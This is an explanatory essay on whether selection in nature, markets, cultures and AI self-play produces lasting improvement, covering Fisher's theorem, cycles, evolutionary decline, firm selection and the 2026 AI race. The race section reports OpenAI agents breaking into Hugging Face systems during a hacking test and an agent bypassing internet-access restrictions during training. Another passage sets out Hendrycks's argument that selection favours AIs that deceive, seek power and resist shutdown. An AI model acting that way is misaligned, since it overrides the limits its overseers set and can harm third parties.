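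Biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether the first term should be called the effect of natural selection. Warren Ewens, who gave a full modern proof in 1989, thinks it should not, because selection also alters the average effects of genes when it changes which genes are common. Ewens and Lessard (2015), in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, also take a negative view of the theorem's long-term relevance. The philosopher Samir Okasha interprets the term as the effect of selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that when a gene's effect depends on which other genes are common, selection itself changes the environment in this sense, so the environment cannot stay constant while selection acts.

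Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, argues that the theorem is valuable because it isolates one component. It explains why organisms seem designed for their own reproductive success and not for the good of the species. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, compares Fisher's method to isolating the effect of gravity on a falling body, whose actual path also depends on friction. He sees no resolution to the disagreement between people who find this useful and people who find it misleading. None of these readings implies that mean fitness must rise overall.

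Both components can be observed in the wild. In *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026) studied three populations of partridge pea, an annual plant, in Minnesota and Iowa. They planted the offspring of one year's plants alongside fresh seed from the parents' generation, so both grew in the same weather. In all six comparisons, genetic change had raised average fitness within one generation. But environmental differences between years generally had larger effects, so a population could adapt and still leave fewer seeds than the year before.

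### When everyone's success lowers the average

Selection can lower mean fitness even when the external environment stays constant. Suppose that in a large population, each cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to make something everybody shares, such as an enzyme that releases food. Everyone then gains 3 units times the fraction of the population that cooperates. If half cooperate, everyone gains 1.5, which leaves cooperators with a net gain of 0.5 and free riders with 1.5. Free riders are ahead by 1 whatever the fraction of cooperators, so they spread. As they do, the mean net gain, which is twice that fraction, falls from 2 when everyone cooperates to 0 when nobody does.

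The next table shows this population over several generations, with fitness equal to 1 plus the payoff. The last two columns split the change to the next generation as Fisher did.

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness | Change credited to selection | Change credited to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.75 | +0.134 | −0.402 |
| 2 | 24% | 1.48 | +0.123 | −0.370 |
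| 3 | 12% | 1.24 | +0.084 | −0.252 |
| 4 | 3% | 1.07 | +0.030 | −0.091 |

Fisher's theorem holds exactly in every generation, but the loss from the worsening "environment" is always three times the gain from selection. The environment here is everybody else's behaviour. This is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) notes that variance in fitness always causes change, but that the change may not be progress.

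Cooperation can survive if its benefits go mainly to other cooperators. Under the rule Gardner gives for relatives, a sacrifice spreads if the recipient's gain in fitness, multiplied by its genetic relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a helper that gives up one unit of fitness has to give a sibling more than two.

It also matters whether selection acts on individuals or groups. William Muir reported in 1996 that hens became less aggressive when he bred from the cages with the best overall record instead of from the best individual layers. Annual mortality fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. Selection can therefore improve the whole group, but only if it acts on the group's performance.

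### Winners that go round in a circle

Selection can also keep replacing one type with another without making overall progress. In *non-transitive competition*, A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively found such a cycle among male side-blotched lizards in California. Orange-throated males hold large territories and take mates from blue-throated males. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep out yellow-throated males, which resemble females and mate by stealth. But yellow-throated males can slip into the territories of orange-throated males, which have too many females to watch. Between 1990 and 1995, the most common type changed from blue to orange to yellow and back towards blue.

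In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and co-authors studied three strains of *E. coli*. The first makes a poison that kills the second. The third resists the poison, and it outgrows the first because it doesn't make any. But resistance also slows growth, so the second strain outgrows the third when there is no poison. On a solid surface, where bacteria compete only with their neighbours, all three strains survived as patches of each displaced patches of another. In a well-mixed flask, the first strain killed the second and then lost to the third. Selection had eliminated the fastest-growing strain and left a slower one.

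Each new winner in a cycle beats its predecessor. Someone who compared each type only with the one before it would record an unbroken series of improvements, even though the tenth winner might be identical to the first. Game-playing AI programs can cycle in the same way.

### Selection that ends in decline

If free riders reduce mean fitness far enough, the whole population can die out, which biologists call *evolutionary suicide*. Suppose that in the public-goods example, a harsher climate kills a fifth of each type's offspring. Relative fitness does not change, so free riders still spread. Mean fitness is 1.6 when half the population cooperates, so the population grows. Once nobody cooperates, mean fitness is 0.8, and a population of one million shrinks to less than one individual in 62 generations.

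Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer observed something similar in a 2003 laboratory study. When starved, the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gathers into groups in which some cells become hardy spores. Cheating strains produce few spores on their own but more than their share in mixed groups. After the researchers mixed cheaters with cooperators and starved them repeatedly, some cheaters became so common that their populations crashed, and several populations died out.

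Small populations can also decline because selection is too weak to overcome chance. In an asexual population, offspring inherit all their parent's harmful mutations and may acquire more. If the individuals with the fewest mutations all happen to leave no offspring, the population loses its least-mutated class, which is very hard to recreate. The next-best class can then disappear too, and so on. Biologists call this *Muller's ratchet*, after the geneticist Hermann Muller.

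In the standard model, if each individual acquires *U* new harmful mutations on average and each mutation reduces fitness by a proportion *s*, a population of *N* contains about

*N* × e^(−*U*/*s*)

individuals in the best class. If *U* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.1, a population of one million has about 6,700 of them, enough to make losing them all by chance unlikely for a long time. A population of 1,000 has about seven, and will probably lose them soon. In 1990 Lin Chao repeatedly bred a virus from single individuals, which made chance as strong as possible. After 40 rounds its fitness had fallen by about a fifth. Sex slows the ratchet because offspring can inherit the undamaged parts of two different genomes.

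Chance also removes the variation that selection needs. In an ideal population of 50 breeding animals, about 1% of the genetic variation disappears per generation, or half of it in 69 generations. Large populations lose it more slowly. Shaw and colleagues found substantial variation in fitness in their partridge peas, although biologists had long assumed that selection had already used up most of it in established wild populations.

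### The Red Queen

In 1973 the palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen noticed that old groups of organisms in the fossil record seemed no safer from extinction than young ones. If a genus had a 5% chance of dying out in its first million years, it still had about a 5% chance of dying out in its twentieth million. This was puzzling, because twenty million years of adaptation should have made the genus better at surviving.

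Van Valen suggested that every other species had been adapting too. An antelope that runs faster than its ancestors gains no lasting safety if lions also become faster. He called this the *Red Queen* hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. Fisher had anticipated part of the idea. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes his view that evolution in associated organisms was probably a more important cause of environmental decline than changes in climate.

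The fossil pattern is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Later studies found exceptions, and a constant risk of extinction could also come from asteroids, volcanoes and changes in climate that strike old and young groups alike. Experiments with parasites test the mechanism more directly. In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and co-authors revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from different layers of mud in a Belgian pond. On average, the fleas were infected more often by parasites from their own layer than by parasites from earlier or later layers. The parasites seem to have kept adapting to whichever fleas were common at the time. If they had simply become better at infecting fleas, the latest parasites should have done best against fleas from every layer.

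But coevolution can accumulate improvements. Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey grew bacteria with a virus that attacks them, and found that later bacteria resisted more strains of the virus while later viruses infected more strains of bacteria. Neither side gained a lasting advantage, yet both became more capable. When Alex Hall and co-authors followed the same species for longer, this escalation gave way to fluctuation, probably because resisting or infecting every strain reduced fitness too much. So the Red Queen is compatible with cycles, rising capability, or one followed by the other.

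### The dispute over progress in evolution

Life began with simple cells and now includes whales and people, so the maximum complexity of living things has increased. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this is not evidence of a drive towards complexity. Life had to start close to the minimum complexity a living thing can have. Lineages could then become more complex but could not fall below that minimum, so the maximum would rise even if increases and decreases were equally likely. Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers at random between a wall and a gutter and eventually falls into the gutter.

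Suppose many lineages start at zero and move up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability, except that a lineage at zero can only move up. Their average position is about 8 after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. Most lineages stay fairly close to zero while a few move far away, much as bacteria remain very common in a world that also contains elephants. This kind of progress has no ceiling, but it slows down, because doubling the average takes four times as many steps.

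Now suppose each step has a 51% chance of going up. After 100 steps the average is about 9, compared with 8 without the bias, a difference that would be hard to detect in a patchy fossil record. After 10,000 steps it is more than 200, compared with 80. A small drive towards complexity could therefore be almost undetectable over short periods and still dominate in the long run.

In his review of Gould's book, Richard Dawkins preferred to measure whether lineages accumulate features that improve their adaptation to a particular way of life, rather than whether they become more complex. An eye has many parts that work together, and random change would almost never assemble them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes Darwin's explanation, in which a light-sensitive patch becomes an eye through many rounds of selection, each improving on the last.

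Dawkins thinks that *arms races* between species are the main source of such progress. In 1979 he and John Krebs cited measurements that suggested both hoofed mammals and the carnivores that hunted them had evolved larger brains relative to their bodies over tens of millions of years, although other researchers have disputed these measurements. In an arms race, equipment improves even if the same proportion of hunts succeed. But the improvement depends on the rival. Many birds that settled on islands without predators lost the ability to fly, because growing and maintaining wings takes a lot of energy.

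Gould and Dawkins can both be right, because Gould was explaining how complexity spread across all of life, while Dawkins was explaining how particular organs improved. Their disagreement about a general drive is partly empirical, and in 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea proposed three tests for such a drive.

- If there is a strong drive upwards, the minimum should rise as well as the maximum.
- Descendants should exceed their ancestors more often than they fall short of them.
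- Groups that live far from the minimum should still show an upward skew, because the wall cannot be causing it there.

Whether evolution shows a trend depends on the trait. Bacteria still thrive, so the minimum complexity of life as a whole has not risen much. McShea measured how much the bones along the spine differ from one another in several groups of mammals, and found that these differences increased no more often than they decreased. By contrast, John Alroy compared the body sizes of related species of North American fossil mammals in 1998 and found that the later species were on average about 9% heavier than the earlier ones.

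Rosenberg and McShea distinguish trends from tendencies in *Philosophy of Biology*. The rising maximum is a trend, and it would exist with or without an underlying tendency to rise. To predict what happens after a mass extinction or on another planet, we would need to know whether that tendency exists.

### What sustained improvement requires

Birch suspects that no theory can show that selection always maximizes fitness. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether a particular case met them. Even the conditions for selection to occur at all are hard to state. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) finds counterexamples to the standard formulations. But the failures described so far suggest four conditions that make lasting improvement likely.

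The first is a stable criterion, so that a change that counts as an improvement today still counts as one later. Breeders can set one deliberately. In an Illinois experiment that began in 1896, they selected maize for high oil content, and the oil in its kernels rose from about 5% to more than 20% over a century. In a second line they selected for low oil, and progress stopped when there was almost none left. Lenski's bacteria also face the same conditions every day, and they kept getting fitter.

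Heritable variation also has to keep arriving. Without it, selection finds the best type already present and stops, as in the first table.

Selection can preserve improvements only if inheritance is accurate enough. If a genome has 10,000 positions and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a copying error, only about 37% of offspring are exact copies. If most errors are harmful, a superior type can maintain itself only if it leaves about 2.7 times as many offspring as its rivals. With an error rate of 1 in a million per position, 99% of copies are exact and an advantage of about 1% is enough. But without copying errors, a population would produce no new variation, so improvement needs a low but nonzero error rate.

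Even when genes are copied perfectly, selection cannot give everyone the fittest combination if reproduction breaks it up. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have the highest fitness, because one copy protects against malaria without causing sickle-cell disease. When two of them have children, on average half the children inherit the same combination, a quarter have sickle-cell disease, and a quarter have no protection. Selection therefore keeps both versions of the gene in the population.

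Finally, the competing types must not beat one another in a cycle. Researchers can check this by making each new type compete against all the earlier ones, as they did with the revived parasites. A new type that beats only the currently dominant type may be part of a cycle, but if newer types also keep beating older ones by growing margins, they are probably getting better.

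## What competition between firms, states and cultures guarantees

Some people expect AI to keep improving because anyone who stops developing it will fall behind their rivals. A company that rejects a useful technology loses customers to one that adopts it, and a country that rejects it may lose a war. If rivalry works this way, progress can continue without a dependable trend or lucky inventors. But rivalry is a form of selection, so it produces lasting improvement only under much the same conditions as natural selection does.

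### Whether markets leave only efficient firms

Economists first used this argument to defend their theory of the firm. The theory assumes that managers maximize profits, and critics had objected that managers lack the information to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that the market can select well-run firms even if nobody in them has any foresight. He imagined thousands of travellers who pick roads out of Chicago at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so the travellers on it are soon the only ones still moving, and an onlooker might think they had planned well.

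Alchian claimed only that a firm survives if it makes a profit, which need not be the largest possible profit. It has to beat only its actual competitors, who may all be performing poorly. Survivors may also just be lucky. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years. So a company's long life is not evidence of skill unless we know how many similar companies failed.

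In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that economists can assume firms maximize profits, because firms that behave as if they do prosper and expand, while others shrink unless outsiders support them. Sidney Winter asked in 1964 what would have to be true for this to work. Profitable firms would have to expand and keep the habits that made them profitable. Firms with worse habits would have to enter more slowly than the market removed them. Some firms would also have to be maximizing already, because competition cannot select a method that nobody uses. Hodgson (1994) observed in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Friedman's argument nevertheless remained better known than Winter's.

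Firms that maximize profits don't always survive competition. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can outlast a profit-maximizing rival by giving up some of its own profit to hurt the rival more. Suppose two firms each earn 10, and one starts a price war that cuts its own profit to 8 and its rival's to 5. If only one of them can survive, the firm that started the price war is now more likely to do so. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends almost certainly fail in the end, because they pay out cash that would have carried them through bad years, while firms that follow other rules have some chance of lasting forever.

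Even if profit-maximizing firms drive out the rest, the economy may not become efficient. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modelled firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Profit maximizers won under reasonable conditions, but as they expanded, their output changed prices and therefore which of them were most profitable, so the economy could cycle indefinitely. In one example it produced less than its resources and technology allowed. Adding a capital market made matters worse, because investors with mistaken beliefs could grow richer and keep badly run firms in business.

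Real markets remove inefficient producers, though slowly and incompletely. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all the growth in output per worker in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. Yet Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes about twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection of research on how organizations evolve gives one possible reason. Large firms may have institutional advantages that let them survive as weak competitors, while small firms have to compete well to last.

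### When markets reward accurate beliefs

A better trader is easier to define than a better firm. In Blume and Easley's basic example, traders repeatedly bet on which of two events will happen. Each saves a fixed share of her wealth and divides it between the two bets according to how likely she thinks each event is.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One trader knows this and another thinks the coin is fair. They start with equal wealth and save the same share of it. Each head raises the first trader's wealth by 20% relative to the second's, and each tail lowers it by 20%. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the first trader has about 7.5 times as much as the second, and after 500 tosses with 300 heads, about 24,000 times as much. The market's estimate of the chance of heads is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it moves from 55% to almost exactly 60%.

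Patience can reverse this result. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − distance of beliefs from the truth.

The discount factor measures patience, and in this example it equals the share of wealth that the trader saves. The distance is a standard measure called relative entropy, which is 0 for the accurate trader and about 0.020 for the one who thinks the coin is fair. If the accurate trader saves 96% of her wealth each round and the mistaken trader saves 99% of his, their indexes are about −0.041 and −0.030. The mistaken trader has the higher index, so he ends up with nearly all the wealth and the market settles on his estimate of 50%.

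In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives in a much wider class of economies, as long as markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade on every possible event. In incomplete markets, traders with accurate beliefs may lose. If optimists bid up an asset's price, accurate traders may sensibly spend more now and save less, which eventually drives them out. Coury finds that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never converge on the truth.

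The theorem also assumes that the economy has a maximum size. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) notes that selection can fail when consumption grows too quickly. So the best-known guarantee that markets reward accuracy does not extend to the open-ended growth some people expect from AI.

Even where the theorem holds, the market can only select the best beliefs its traders already hold. If one trader thinks the chance of heads is 50% and another, who is further from the truth, thinks it is 80%, the first wins and the market's estimate stays at 50% until someone with a better estimate arrives.

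### Whether more competition brings more innovation

Competition keeps improving products only if it makes firms invent new ones. Economists have long disagreed about whether it does. A firm with no rivals is under little pressure to invent, but a firm whose rivals will immediately copy or undercut its invention has little reason to pay for research.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2005) argued that competition can both encourage and discourage innovation. It compared the patents of 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994 with the profit margins in their industries, treating thin margins as a sign of strong competition. Companies patented most at intermediate levels of competition.

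Their explanation depends on how evenly matched the firms are. Level rivals innovate to get ahead of each other, and they try harder when competition is fierce. A firm that has fallen behind then tries less hard, because catching up would only bring it into a fierce contest. The invented numbers below show how this produces the upside-down U, assuming that an innovation puts a level firm in the lead and lets a firm that is behind catch up.

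| Competition | Yearly chance of an innovation when level | Yearly chance when one is behind | Share of time level | Innovations per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 50% | 83% | 1.7 |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | 50% | 3.0 |
| Fierce | 60% | 10% | 14% | 1.7 |

Under fierce competition, level firms innovate quickly, but they are seldom level. One soon pulls ahead, and the other has little reason to follow.

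Later studies have not consistently found the upside-down U. Juan Correa re-examined the British data in 2012 and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s but was unrelated to it afterward. In 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a slightly negative relationship among American manufacturers, perhaps because they were less evenly matched than British firms. Studies of competition from Chinese imports also conflict. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found that this competition led European firms to patent more, while David Autor and co-authors found that it led American firms to patent less.

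The evidence supports the explanation better than it supports the curve. In a laboratory experiment that Aghion and others published in 2018, stronger competition made players who were level with their rivals invest more in research and made those who were behind invest less. If this also applies to AI companies, the pressure to innovate is greatest when several of them are close together and weakens if one pulls far ahead.

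### States that decline a useful technology

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe observes that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another, and he proposes a mechanism that could make a version of the view true. People can choose which technologies to adopt, but societies that decline a technology with large military or economic advantages tend to lose ground to those that adopt it. Over time, the surviving societies come to resemble one another, whatever their members wanted.

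Dafoe claims that this happens only under certain conditions. The most important is scale. The pressure that limits people's choices becomes visible when a historian studies a continent over five centuries, but a ten-year study of one laboratory will show only people arguing and making choices. The technology also has to give its users a real advantage, and there have to be rivals able to use it.

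Japan could resist advances in weapons technology for as long as its isolation protected it from rivals. Its armies used large numbers of guns in the sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country and restricted contact with foreigners, they also restricted gun-making, and Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries. No foreign power took advantage of this until American warships arrived in 1853. Within two decades, a new government was importing Western weapons, railways and factories.

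The size of the advantage also matters. If declining a technology makes a country's economy grow 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year, the economy will be about 9% smaller after a century than it would have been. Few countries would be conquered because of a gap that small. If growth is 2 percentage points slower, the economy will be about a seventh of the size it would have been, and the country may have to adopt the technology or accept a stronger neighbour's terms.

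Competition between states has also become less deadly. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that about a third of the states that existed between 1816 and 2000 had disappeared, most of them through violence, but that conquest almost stopped eliminating states after 1945. This gives countries more room to refuse a technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Many other countries could build them but rely on allies or treaties instead. Nuclear weapons still exist, however, and the strongest states have them, so this is better evidence that competition can fail to spread a technology than that it can fail to produce one.

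Dafoe's mechanism therefore suggests that if AI brings large military and economic advantages, one country's permanent refusal to adopt it would probably not keep AI out of the world. It does not imply that AI will improve forever, or that countries cannot agree on limits that bind all the serious rivals.

### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks that competition between cultures has become too weak to keep them healthy. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says that selection serves first to stop things from getting worse, though people usually think of it as a way to make them better. Cultures have to keep up with changing conditions, and they are more likely to do so if there are many of them, failures disappear quickly, conditions change slowly and the cultures undergo little random change.

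Hanson believes that all four have moved in the wrong direction since 1700. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures then, and most lived so close to starvation that a harmful custom could destroy them. The world economy took about a thousand years to double, and people tried to do things as their parents had. Governments have since merged these cultures into one or two hundred nations, whose elites share much the same values. Rich and peaceful cultures rarely die out, the economy doubles in less than 20 years, and young activists keep changing customs without asking whether the changes will help their society last.

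The more independent cultures there are, the more likely it is that at least one has a custom that suits some new condition. If each culture has a 10% chance of having such a custom, the chance that none has it is 59% with five cultures and about 0.003% with 100.

Hanson calls the result *cultural drift*, and his main example is falling birth rates. A shrinking population would eventually innovate less, and fast-growing groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would take over. He estimates that there are 400,000 Amish and that their number doubles every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 410 million after two centuries and eight billion after 286 years. Hanson expects these groups to be less interested in technology and open inquiry. Once they became rich, they would probably drift and decline in turn, so his theory is also cyclical.

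The forecast assumes that exponential growth will continue for almost three centuries, which is as risky an assumption here as it is for computers. One commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* expects some members of these groups to rediscover liberal values and break away as the groups grow. The post itself makes the more basic objection that selection is working as it should if a culture stops having children and a more fertile one replaces it. A commenter who appears to be Hanson replies that we would lose things we value about our culture, and that the fall of such a global culture would do widespread damage. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns what we value rather than a breakdown of selection.

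Some of Hanson's evidence is also open to question. He says industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones, and infers that competition between cultures matters more than change within them. But Aghion's results and the later tests show no such simple pattern. Cultures also borrow from one another. Ivan points out that the finance departments of two companies may have more in common than finance and engineering within one company. Other critics note that people can spot a harmful trend and correct it deliberately, as they did when they adopted vaccines without waiting for epidemics to eliminate every society that lacked them.

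Hanson has become somewhat more optimistic that humanity can solve the problem if broadly human-level AI, or software copies of human brains, appears before civilization declines. Many competing AI cultures might restore the variety and selection that he thinks humans have lost. Even if he is right, drift takes generations, so it is a weak objection to forecasts that AI will transform research within a few decades.

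### When the winners are not better off

Competition can preserve what helps a group survive without making its members' lives better. Cultural selection worked well in 1700 by Hanson's standard, even though peasants regularly suffered war, famine and disease. Several writers fear that AI will widen the gap between what helps groups survive and what is good for their members.

Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a possible future in which digital minds can copy themselves, so selection among them could be very fast. In one scenario, they become more efficient by handing over more and more of their thinking to specialized programs, until no conscious mind is left. In another, the minds remain conscious, but leisure, humour, art and play disappear because they take time and bring no competitive advantage. Capability and output could keep rising in both scenarios.

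Suppose one population reinvests everything it can and grows by 10% a year. Another starts at the same size but reinvests only nine-tenths as much, spending the rest on things it enjoys, so it grows by 9%. After a century, the second population is about 5,500 times larger than when it started, but its share of the total has fallen from 50% to 29%. After 1,000 years, its share is about 0.01%. While there is room to grow, a population can fall behind without becoming poor. The loss is more serious once all resources are in use, because then one population can expand only by taking resources from the other.

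A good reply to Bostrom's argument is that the population that values enjoyment could reinvest everything now and enjoy itself later, just as the patient trader outlasted the accurate one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, similarly argues in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) that people whose AI systems share their goals can copy most of the strategies a ruthless competitor would use to gain influence. Competition would then select for patience without selecting against human values. But Christiano lists ways this could fail. For example, a ruthless competitor may threaten to destroy things that only the other side cares about.

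Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the argument to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and some versions spread more than others, which is all natural selection requires. Companies and armies under pressure will hand over more decisions to whichever systems get results. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that deceive people, seek power and are hard to switch off.

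In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that selection by people with foresight works differently from selection in the wild. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves, and customers may likewise prefer obedient AI. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they began to reproduce without human supervision. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people will keep control of which systems get copied and can tell an obedient system from one that only appears obedient.

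*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system seeking power. Today's economy serves people fairly well because it depends on their work and spending. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind their competitors, and workers will no longer receive most of the income. States funded mainly by taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to their citizens.

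In the milder version of this future, people become richer but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many struggle to afford necessities while output booms.

Governments can change what competition rewards. In 1990 the United States passed a law that capped sulphur dioxide from power plants at about half its 1980 level and let companies trade permits. Companies then also competed to cut pollution cheaply. A rule that covers every competitor puts none of them at a disadvantage, so firms that would never have acted alone can accept it. Governments could similarly tax AI profits to support people whose wages fall.

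Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition can also undermine the rules. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. A state may also hesitate to restrain its own companies if it fears a foreign rival. These obstacles are real, but they do not show that regulation must fail, since power companies also had money and lobbyists when they were regulated in 1990.

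### The race between AI developers in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is fairly direct evidence that rivalry can weaken a safety rule, since the company had set the rule for itself.

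In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI slowed its training despite competition. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's own account, describes how the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, a few days later.

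*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry and seek global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first of these steps on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

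Later that month, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) says the company halted other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which the models used tools. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Competitors kept going, and Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September.

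Competitive pressure was evidently not strong enough to prevent every pause, but a short pause leaves a company only slightly behind. If leading systems double in capability every four months, a company that stops for two weeks falls about 8% behind where it would have been. If it stops for a year, its rivals' systems end up eight times as capable as its own. The pauses also followed serious security failures, which can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, so stopping may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest. Investors do not seem to have expected it to collapse. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026), although this was a target rather than a completed deal.

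A pause lasting years would be a much harder test, and no leading developer has committed to pausing alone. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). Rivals abroad would also have to slow down. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). A binding limit would require them to agree on what to restrict and how to check each other's compliance.

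## Whether AI systems that train against or rewrite themselves keep improving

Researchers who train AI systems by selection can choose what to reward, keep every past version and repeat the process millions of times. They can therefore try to create the conditions for lasting improvement that nature and markets often lack. Some systems train by competing against themselves, and others rewrite computer programs, including their own.

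### How self-play works

In *self-play*, a program improves by playing against itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the loop. Training starts with any player, even one that moves at random. A learning algorithm adjusts it until the new version beats the old one. The new version then becomes the opponent, and the process repeats. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, which helps because a player that wins nearly every game learns almost nothing from another win. Self-play has produced programs that play chess and Go better than any human.

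The loop assumes that a player who can beat the latest version would also beat all the earlier ones. This is true if every player has a rating and the higher-rated player tends to win, as the Elo system in chess assumes. The assumption can fail if players beat one another in a cycle.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss splits into a ranked part and a cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies a simple version of this split to language models. A player's rating is its average result against everyone, the ranked part of a match is the difference between the two players' ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder. The cyclic parts of a player's results average zero, so a cyclic advantage over one opponent always comes with a cyclic disadvantage against another.

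The table shows two invented series of three players. In both, the cyclic part adds 10 percentage points to each player's chance of beating its predecessor, and to the first player's chance of beating the third. Ratings rise by 2 points per version in one series and fall by 2 in the other.

| Match | Win rate if ratings rise | Win rate if ratings fall |
|---|---|---|
| Second against first | 62% | 58% |
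| Third against second | 62% | 58% |
| Third against first | 44% | 36% |

Testing each version only against its predecessor would show steady improvement in both series, even though the players in one are getting worse.

Some games are purely cyclic. In one that Balduzzi and colleagues call the *disc game*, we can picture each player as a position on a clock face that beats every position up to six hours behind it. If self-play starts with a player at 12 o'clock, the best reply is at 3, the best reply to that is at 6, then 9, and the fourth win in a row brings it back to 12.

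### Cycles in real games

*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that most real games lie between fully ranked and fully cyclic. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose more specifically that cycles are largest at middling skill and shrink towards both extremes. For each of several games, they created about 1,000 artificial players, including some that tried to lose, and made them play one another. They found the pattern in games that people play for fun, such as Connect Four and tic-tac-toe. If skill is plotted as height and the size of the cycles as width, the result looks like a spinning top.

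This is probably because many mediocre styles counter one another, but there are few ways to beat or lose to almost everyone. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in more than 10,000 records of real games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Their proof uses players who encode an identifying number in their opening moves and then win or lose according to a prearranged list. Nobody would play like this, so the proof is weak evidence about how often cycles disrupt training in practice.

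If the spinning-top model of games is accurate, self-play becomes more reliable as players get stronger. But in this model the range of strategies narrows to the best possible ones, so even smooth progress in such a game has a ceiling.

In the game Colonel Blotto, two players divide their coins among several areas, and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. The better the players, the more strategies they have to mix to avoid being predictable. Blotto is a common model of elections, so political or commercial competition between AI systems might resemble it more than chess.

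### Training against past opponents

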